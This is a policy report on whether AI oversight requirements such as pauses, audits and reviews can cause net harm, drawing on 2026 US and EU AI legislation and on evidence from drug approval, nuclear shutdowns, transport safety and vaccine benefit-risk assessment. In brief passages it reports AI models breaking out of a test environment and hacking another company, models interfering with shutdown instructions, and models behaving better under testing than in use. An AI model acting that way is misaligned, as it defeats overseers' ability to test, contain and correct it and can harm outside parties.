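# Whether AI oversight requirements such as pauses, audits and reviews can cause net harm

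## What do pauses, audits and reviews require, and what would count as net harm?

AI oversight requirements are binding duties on companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pause, undergo an audit or pass a review. Nearly all of them are less than three years old. Most apply to "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers defend the requirements by pointing to the harm these systems could do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control. Critics reply that the requirements can also injure people, for instance by keeping a useful system from patients who need it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because regulating too early may entrench policies that do not work, while regulating too late may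 leave society exposed to serious risks.

### Pauses, audits, reviews and their voluntary versions

A pause is a halt to the training, release or use of AI systems for a fixed or open-ended period. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) recounts one from June 2026, when the developer Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the US government had directed it to bar foreign nationals from them. Some proposals go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The Act would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it, so nobody can say in advance how long the pause would last.

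In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims, systems or compliance. Illinois will require an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

A review is an assessment that a developer must complete before it may train, release or use a system. One example is the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act, which a company will have to complete before it sells a "high-risk" system, once that part of the Act applies. Audits and reviews can involve much the same work, but a developer can keep selling its model during an audit, so the burden is mostly money and staff. A review also makes the developer wait, by design.

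Governments also use voluntary forms of oversight. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a framework for developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models 30 days before release. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days. Slaughter and May report that the administration nearly issued the order in May, withdrew it over fears that it would block innovation, and then shortened the period to meet industry's concerns. Worry about the harm of delay has thus shaped American policy even though participation is voluntary.

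The line between binding and voluntary oversight is less sharp in practice than in law. Under a 2026 California law, a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit as evidence in its favour, so its lawyers may tell it to buy one even though no statute requires it.

### The rules at the start of December 2026

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
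| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and registration for auditors; no duty to undergo an audit | Law since September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | A framework similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Annual audit | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Testing by the developer; the regulator may evaluate, restrict or recall a model | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
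| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary 30-day access before release | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Annual audit, continuing outside assessment, emergency pause | Pending, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Ability to shut a model down, emergency pause | Pending |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Ziosi notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This approach lets companies choose their precautions and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim.

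California's two auditor laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to undergo audits, as the legal-news site Mondaq explains. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or other interest would impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that can demonstrate expertise in AI risks. It also makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim in a lawsuit that a model caused harm.

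Mandatory audits may follow soon. A California state report of 16 November recommended that licensed verification organizations continuously assess large developers' models, and that state officials gain the power to halt a model immediately if a catastrophe is imminent. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. The plan also includes a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California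 Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

The EU AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers than any American statute in the table. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and may then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

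Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The two most relevant bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), both reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models would have to hire an independent auditor every year if they had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the preceding three years. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organization with continuing access to their records. That organization would judge whether the precautions are good enough, which is harder than checking whether a developer follows its framework.

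The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a pause in the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Such a risk is roughly that of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

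The AI Kill Switch Act gives a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a shutdown after an incident such as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage or a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. The Act sets no expiry date for an order. A developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Where a halt withholds something useful, it does more harm the longer it lasts, so the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates are a safeguard that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

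The FRONTIER Act has changed since October. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on the same subjects (preemption). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, plans to keep pushing for it, according to Crowell & Moring.

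Because of this timetable, none of the American laws in the table has yet forced a frontier developer to undergo an audit or wait for a review, so claims that such duties do more harm than good, or the reverse, are predictions.

### From cost to net harm

Indirect harm comes from an oversight requirement rather than from the AI system it covers. It can arise in five ways. The most familiar is delay, when people go without a useful system while its developer waits. Displacement occurs when the restricted work moves to other developers, countries or uses, where precautions may be weaker. Diversion occurs when engineers who would have made a system safer spend their time proving compliance instead. False assurance occurs when an auditor or reviewer passes a dangerous system and people trust it more than they would have without the audit or review. Finally, a required test can itself go wrong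 and hurt someone.

Accidents can happen during testing. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company. Such an accident counts as indirect harm only if the developer would not have run the test without the rule.

That condition applies to all five routes. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the requirement, and the requirement's harms and benefits are differences from it. A requirement causes net harm when the harm it causes, including lost benefits, exceeds the harm it prevents.

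Suppose a compulsory review delays a diagnostic system by six months. During the delay, 30 patients die whom the system would have saved, but the reviewers find a fault that would have killed 100 people. The review has done no net harm, because 70 more people are alive than would have been without it. If the fault would have killed only 20, the same review would have done net harm, causing ten more deaths than it prevented. Now suppose the developer would have spent four of the six months on its own tests anyway. The requirement then adds only two months of delay and, if the deaths are spread evenly over time, accounts for only ten of the 30. Its benefit may also be smaller, since the developer's own tests might have found the fault.

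Whether an oversight rule does net harm depends on how much harm it prevents and how much of the burden attributed to it would have arisen anyway. The existence of a burden isn't enough to show net harm, because every rule imposes one, including rules that plainly save lives. Equally, an audit that uncovers a real danger can still do net harm if it delays work worth more than averting that danger. Counting accidents also misses the benefit of better evidence. SB 53 exists partly to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, as Ziosi explains, and an incident report that prevents nothing this year may improve the rule that a legislature writes next year.

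Whether a requirement counts as net harm can depend on what it is compared with. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption of state AI laws. He was comparing the bill with keeping those laws. The bill would presumably have come out ahead if he had compared it with having no AI laws at all. People who want more oversight can also make net-harm claims, and the baselines they use need the same scrutiny.

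Financial losses need to be counted separately from injury and death. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist attributes to faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it measures money rather than the number of people harmed. A financial loss may lead to harm if a poorer government or household buys less health care, but that link needs its own evidence. Similarly, an auditor's fee is a cost to the developer, which doesn't by itself mean that anyone is harmed.

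Lawmakers have begun to write comparisons of benefits and risks into their bills, but mostly for models rather than for oversight rules. The FRONTIER Act defines precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The definition does not apply this test to audits or suspension orders. The AI Kill Switch Act comes a little closer to assessing the rules, since it requires the Secretary to consider the risk of a shutdown measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

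A leaked draft bill that Anthropic has reportedly offered to lawmakers goes further and would have courts consider the harms of restricting a model, including harm to the developer. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, objected that the draft lists no considerations in favor of restriction. If he has read the draft correctly, his objection is a good one, because a court that weighs only the harm of restriction will find net harm too often. Regulators make the opposite mistake if they weigh only the harm of AI, and will hardly ever find net harm.

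## Have safety rules in other fields cost lives?

Some safety rules probably have cost lives, although the quality of the evidence varies widely. Governments have imposed safety rules on medicines, power stations and transport for decades, so researchers can compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the rules. In the clearest cases of harm, a rule took away something useful and people replaced it with something more dangerous.

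### Drug approval and the "drug lag"

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A 1938 law let the agency block drugs it considered unsafe. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs work, which in practice means running large clinical trials.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted that roughly the old rate would have continued without the law, so he blamed the law for nearly all of the decline. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients had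 saved by not buying ineffective ones, and judged those savings to be small. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would have.

This estimate assumes that the 1950s boom would have continued, but companies may have used up the easier discoveries. Comparisons with Europe offer a partial check, because European governments regulated drugs more lightly at the time. In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell found that roughly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States over the previous decade, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the number of new drugs companies produced per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain.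 Something other than the American law therefore caused much of the decline, and Peltzman's figure is probably too high.

Counts of new drugs and losses in dollars don't measure how many people died. Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Americans were better off for the lag in this case, because it kept them from taking a harmful drug.

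Defenders of the FDA usually cite thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data until the applicant gave up. However, she was acting under the 1938 law, so the case supports compulsory safety review more than it supports the proof-of-effectiveness requirement that Peltzman evaluated.

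A better argument for the 1962 requirement is that some drugs seem to work until they are properly tested. In the 1980s American doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a randomized trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The FDA had approved both drugs for their effect on heartbeats, without evidence about survival. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that in some areas of medicine the agency still approves most new drugs based on such indirect measures. The paper also notes that Europe later tightened its rules towards the American standard, and that many observers now consider European regulation stricter.

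One study estimated both the benefit of faster drug review and the harm from unsafe drugs in years of life. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster decisions gained patients well over 100,000 years of life, and that drugs later found to be unsafe took away at most 56,000. The gains are rough because they are economic estimates converted into years of life. Still, the study is decent evidence that slow review had been causing deaths. It compares fast review with slow review, so it cannot show that patients would be better off with no review.

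### False approval and false refusal

A regulator that decides on uncertain evidence will sometimes approve a product that does more harm than good (a false approval, or Type I error) and sometimes block or delay one that does more good than harm (a false refusal, or Type II error). Health agencies face the same trade-off when they decide whether to pause a vaccine. Critics argue that the FDA worries too much about false approvals because the victims of false refusals go unnoticed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says these victims lie in an "invisible graveyard".

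Drug trials normally hold the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked which threshold would minimize the total harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper of the same title. They assume that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that each possibility is equally likely before the trial. The expected harm is then:

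½ × (N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½ × (N·c₂·β + n·γ·N·c₂)

The first bracket covers a useless drug. N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance of false approval, and c₁ is the harm side effects do to each patient. The n people who take the drug during the trial suffer the same harm. The second bracket covers a drug that works, where β is the chance of false refusal and c₂ is the harm the disease does to each untreated patient. The last term is the harm from delay, since everyone with the disease waits longer when the trial is larger. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 people in each group does 4% as much harm as refusing the drug.

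The regulator can choose the size of the trial and the strength of evidence it demands. If it accepts weaker evidence, it is more likely to approve a useless drug (α rises) and less likely to reject an effective one (β falls). A larger trial makes both errors less likely but adds to the delay. When the two errors are equally harmful, the best cut-off is midway between the results expected from a useless drug and an effective one. The more harmful the disease is compared with the side effects, the weaker the evidence the regulator should accept.

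The authors estimated the harms using American data from 2010 and a scale on which 0 is full health and 1 is death. They set the harm of side effects at 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so by this measure refusing a good drug for it is about ten times as harmful, per patient, as approving a useless one.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each trial group | Threshold with least total harm | Conventional threshold |
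|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 2.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

These are the 2015 figures. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

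By the working paper's method, the FDA's 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the sample and too lenient for the other five. Those five include diabetes, chronic lung disease and chronic kidney disease, and together they account for about three quarters of all cases of illness in the sample, so the threshold is too lenient for most patients.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that the best threshold for a pancreatic cancer drug jumps from 27.9% to 51.2% if the drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%. With a 30% chance, the same formulas give about 11%. The model also counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of wrongly rejecting an effective drug, as if every such drug were a cure. Most new drugs do much less, so the thresholds for deadly diseases are probably too loose. Using one figure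 for side effects also loosens the thresholds for cancer drugs, which are often unusually toxic. Finally, the model leaves out how companies would respond to an easier test, which gives them less reason to run good trials.

The FDA has not adopted disease-by-disease thresholds of this kind. Its recent guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, still lists calibration to the Type I error rate as the first way to design such a trial, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

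### Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors almost immediately and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how many people died as a result. The closures make a good test because they were a political reaction to an accident abroad, not a response to any change in the German reactors or electricity market.

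The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power-plant output, and used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. The phase-out reduced nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard-coal plants replaced more than half of that output, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. The researchers then used each plant's emissions and existing estimates of the health damage from air pollution to calculate that the phase-out caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from those deaths.

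The death toll comes from a chain of estimates rather than a count of individual deaths, and the published figures are lower than the first ones. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. What would have happened without the phase-out is also open to dispute, because Germany built more wind and solar power after it decided to close the reactors. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after the team allowed for this. He concedes that the benefits of the phase-out, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, are hard to quantify.

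Japan shut down all of its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and the resulting rise in electricity prices may have caused deaths. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) measures the steps that connect this financial loss to deaths. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and raised electricity prices, so households used less energy, and more people died in very cold weather.

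In an earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) went further and estimated that higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. Their research brief of the same title, based on that version and published by the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. By its estimate, deaths from higher prices would probably pass that total within four years if the rest of Japan responded like the areas in the study. The abstract of the 2021 version omits the claim.

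Even if the claim is correct, it makes the wrong comparison. The deaths from higher prices should be weighed against the future accidents that the shutdown prevents, since the shutdown could not save anyone who died because of the 2011 accident.

If Germany's nuclear phase-out causes the estimated 1,100 deaths a year, it would have to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 15 months to avoid as many deaths as it causes. If the true toll is a quarter of that, it would have to prevent one about every five years. Germany had run nuclear power stations since the 1960s without any such accident. A reactor failure near a large German city could kill many more people than Fukushima did, but it would have to be far deadlier, or quite likely, to change the result. The phase-out therefore probably did net harm.

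This conclusion depends on what replaced the reactors. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* describes a model of closing every nuclear plant in the United States. If coal, gas and oil filled the gap, air pollution would kill 5,200 more people in a year. With more renewable energy available, it would kill 260 more, about one-twentieth as many.

### Child seats on aircraft and seat belts in cars

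US airlines let children under two fly on a parent's lap. A rule requiring safety seats would protect them in a crash, but parents would generally have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) calculates how many families would have to switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

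They estimated that safety seats would prevent only about 0.4 deaths a year, because crashes that a child could survive only in a safety seat are very rare. The rule would do net harm if it caused more than 0.4 additional road deaths a year, which they calculated would happen if about 5–10% of the families switched to driving. The break-even share varied with trip length, the type of driver and how well the seats work, but they thought it unlikely to exceed 15%.

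If no family switched from flying to driving, the rule would cost an estimated $6.4 million per death prevented for each dollar it added to a family's round trip. With 0.4 deaths prevented a year, this implies about 2.6 million family round trips a year. The break-even point is therefore between 130,000 and 260,000 family trips moving from air to road. If the additional ticket cost $200, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each life saved, even if no family drove instead.

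The study does not show that the rule would have caused any deaths. The United States never imposed it, so nobody knows how many families would have switched from flying to driving. The Federal Aviation Administration decided against a requirement in 2005, partly because it expected families to drive. The calculation does provide a specific number to debate. For example, if an airline gave infants free seats, that would remove most of the reason to switch, and the rule would then probably save lives.

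Seat-belt laws, by contrast, saved lives. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared changes in belt use and road deaths across American states, which adopted these laws at different times from 1984 onwards. Each rise of ten percentage points in belt use saved roughly 500 lives a year. The study also tested the economist Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and that their carelessness had cancelled out the benefit of American car-safety standards. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but the study found no significant sign of this.

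That is fewer than the government had claimed, and states that pass seat-belt laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. The benefit is still far larger than any harm the study could detect. One likely reason is that the belts were already in the cars. The laws did not make driving slower or more expensive, so people had no reason to switch to something more dangerous.

### Would drug-style approval suit frontier AI?

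Several policy groups have proposed an "FDA for AI", which would license frontier models before release. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and in a later paper with Carson Ezell. He calls the FDA's system "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they cannot sell without permission. Most of the burden comes from the required trials rather than the decision itself, so deciding quickly would not make an AI approval system fast.

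No American measure in force or pending in Congress goes this far, because a developer could still release a model without waiting for permission.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's system would work well for frontier AI at present. One problem is defining what the regulator would approve. A drug is the same molecule for everyone who takes it, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. But developers and their customers keep changing an AI model after release, by training it further or connecting it to new software, and these changes can make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new review and how far test results for one version apply to the next.

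Testing is a bigger difficulty. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate from a large trial how often it occurs. Catastrophic AI risks have no track record to guide testers. Developers do "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but the testers mostly look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better during a test than in use.

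Applying the drug thresholds to AI requires a probability for each error and an estimate of the harm it would do. A bad drug hurts only the people who take it, but an AI model that helped someone release a virus could kill people who had never used it. The finding that regulators should accept weaker evidence on drugs for deadlier diseases therefore doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence on more powerful AI models. It might justify a quicker decision about a narrow medical system that could harm only the patients it is used on.

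An AI model can also do damage before anyone applies for approval. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company during testing. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would have to oversee training and internal use as well as release.

Enforcement would also be harder for an AI regulator than for the FDA. Doctors, insurers and the patent system all make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug in secret. Even so, five years after the FDA approved its 2008 drugs, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 required follow-up studies. An AI regulator would have less outside help, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell see one advantage for the AI regulator, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-center operators could detect it.

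Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent, and some have shrunk since 2024. California and the EU now require incident reports, which make developers easier to observe. Progress on measuring catastrophic risk matters more, because Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators perhaps the most important obstacle.

Several parts of the FDA's system could be useful without a full approval requirement. The agency collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale and can withdraw its approval, so it can correct mistakes. Its powers also grew gradually. A 1906 law allowed the government only to inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make it worth trying limited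 versions and learning from the results.

Congress could learn slowly how to regulate drugs because after each disaster, however terrible, it could still write a better law. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI risks might not allow this and could justify stricter rules from the start.

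## How do health agencies weigh benefits and risks by scenario?

Health agencies estimate the benefits and harms of a decision under several sets of stated conditions and look for the point at which the balance changes. Regulators used this method, called scenario-based benefit-risk assessment, in 2021 to judge Covid-19 vaccines that had rare but serious side effects. It suits decisions where the right answer depends on the circumstances. For example, a vaccine can be worth taking at age 70 but not at 20, or during a winter wave but not in a summer with few infections.

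### The steps

An agency works through five steps:

1. State the decision and its alternative. The alternative to giving a vaccine might be giving nothing, or giving a different vaccine a few weeks later.
2. Choose outcomes of similar severity. A blood clot that puts someone in intensive care is closer to an intensive-care admission for Covid-19 than to a positive test.
3. Estimate how many of these outcomes the decision prevents and causes, in the same number of people (usually 100,000 or a million) and over a stated period.
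4. Repeat the estimate under other conditions, such as a higher infection rate or a less effective vaccine.
5. Report where the balance changes. The clearest way is to give a break-even value, the value of an uncertain quantity at which benefits equal harms.

For a vaccine, the number of bad outcomes prevented per 100,000 people is roughly:

r × t × e × s

The vaccine's benefit grows with the infection rate, but the number of people it harms, h, does not depend on how much virus is circulating. The benefit and harm are equal when r = h ÷ (t × e × s), where r is the number of infections per 100,000 people each month, t is the number of months the analysis covers, e is the vaccine's effectiveness, and s is the share of infected people who suffer the outcome.

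### The AstraZeneca vaccine in Europe

In spring 2021 doctors linked the AstraZeneca vaccine (Vaxzevria) to a very rare but often fatal combination of blood clots and a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. On 9 April the European Commission asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, to compare this risk with the vaccine's benefits for different groups of people. The EMA responded two weeks later with its *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021).

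The European Medicines Agency put the clotting risk of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine at about 1 case per 100,000 vaccinated people, based on reports to the EU's database of suspected side effects. Doctors do not report every case, so the agency also ran the analysis with a higher figure. For each age group, it compared the clots with the hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent. The main charts assume that the vaccine is 80% effective for four months. The agency's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* gives the three infection rates used, all observed in Europe: 55 per 100,000 people a month (September 2020), 401 (March 2021) and 886 (January 2021).

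People in their twenties were the youngest adults in the charts. At the low rate of 55 infections per 100,000 people a month, 220 of every 100,000 would catch the virus over four months, and the vaccine would prevent 80% of those infections, or 176. If 2% of infected people in this age group need hospital treatment, the vaccine would prevent about 3.5 admissions. At the high rate of 886 a month, 3,544 would catch the virus, and the vaccine would prevent 2,835 infections and about 57 admissions. At either rate, the vaccine would cause about 1.3 clotting cases per 100,000 people.

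| Per 100,000 people aged 20–29 | Low rate (55) | Medium rate (401) | High rate (886) | Caused by clots | Break-even monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions prevented | 3.5 | 26 | 57 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Intensive-care admissions prevented | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 270 |
| Deaths prevented | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 610 |

These numbers illustrate the method and are not EMA's own results. They combine EMA's infection rates with rounded figures on severity and clots from a later study that EMA funded, *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit* (Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues, 2025). They are also based on the assumption that everyone with the clots needs intensive care and that 30% of them die.

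The vaccine is worth giving to young adults at all three infection rates if judged by hospital admissions, but only at the high rate if judged by deaths. Intensive care is probably the fairest comparison, because people with these clots are usually gravely ill. At the low rate, there are about five clotting cases for each intensive care admission prevented, while at the high rate the vaccine prevents about three such admissions for each clotting case. If doctors reported only half the clotting cases, every break-even rate in the table would double.

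The European Medicines Agency based its charts on earlier British ones from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk, according to the agency's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021). The British figures appear in The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). With 2 infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British rate in March 2021, the AstraZeneca vaccine would prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties and cause 1.1 serious harms. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 serious harms.

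In February the British infection rate had been about 6 per 10,000 a day, according to a copy of the charts in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2025). With three times as many infections, vaccination would prevent about 2.4 admissions among people in their twenties, more than twice the harm. The balance for this group reversed within about a month only because infections had fallen.

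Labels such as "low" can mislead. The British low rate works out at 600 infections per 100,000 people a month, which is above EMA's medium rate, probably because the British figure includes untested infections. EMA first published its monthly rates as daily ones, which made infection look about 30 times as common as it was. It corrected this on 26 April.

EMA presented the analysis without changing its position that the vaccine's benefits outweighed the risks for adults of all ages. It left national governments to decide how to use the vaccine given their own infection rates and supplies. Many, including Germany, Italy and Spain, restricted it to people above a cutoff age of between 50 and 60, according to *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* (Brazete, Aguiar and colleagues, 2021).

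### When another vaccine is available

EMA's charts compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, but by May 2021 a French adult who turned down the AstraZeneca vaccine could expect a different one soon. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* (Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues, 2021) models the choice France faced from May to September: keep using the vaccine alongside the others, or stop. It also counts the infections that vaccinated people would no longer pass on.

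| Age group | Covid-19 deaths prevented | Deaths from clots |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 4 | 12 |
| 30–39 | 6 | 9 |
| 55 and over | 355 | 3 |

The first two rows show results if France offers the vaccine to all adults, and the last shows results if France offers it only to people aged 55 and over. For that older group, the benefits far exceeded the harms under every set of assumptions tested. For young adults, the vaccine did not prevent more deaths than it caused under any of them. Between ages 40 and 54, whether it did depended on the course of the epidemic and the speed of vaccination.

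The best policy for young adults differed from the best one for the health system. France would have had about 38,100 Covid-19 hospital admissions if it offered the vaccine to every adult, 42,400 if it restricted the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and 45,900 if it stopped using it. Young adults spread the virus, so vaccinating them sooner protects older people. A government that looked only at total admissions would have asked people in their twenties to accept a small risk of death mainly for the benefit of others.

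The model assumed that France would give 100,000 doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine a day and that other vaccines would not replace any unused doses. France gave only 30,000 to 50,000 a day in May and June. Tran Kiem and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits would be much smaller if other vaccines could replace the unused doses.

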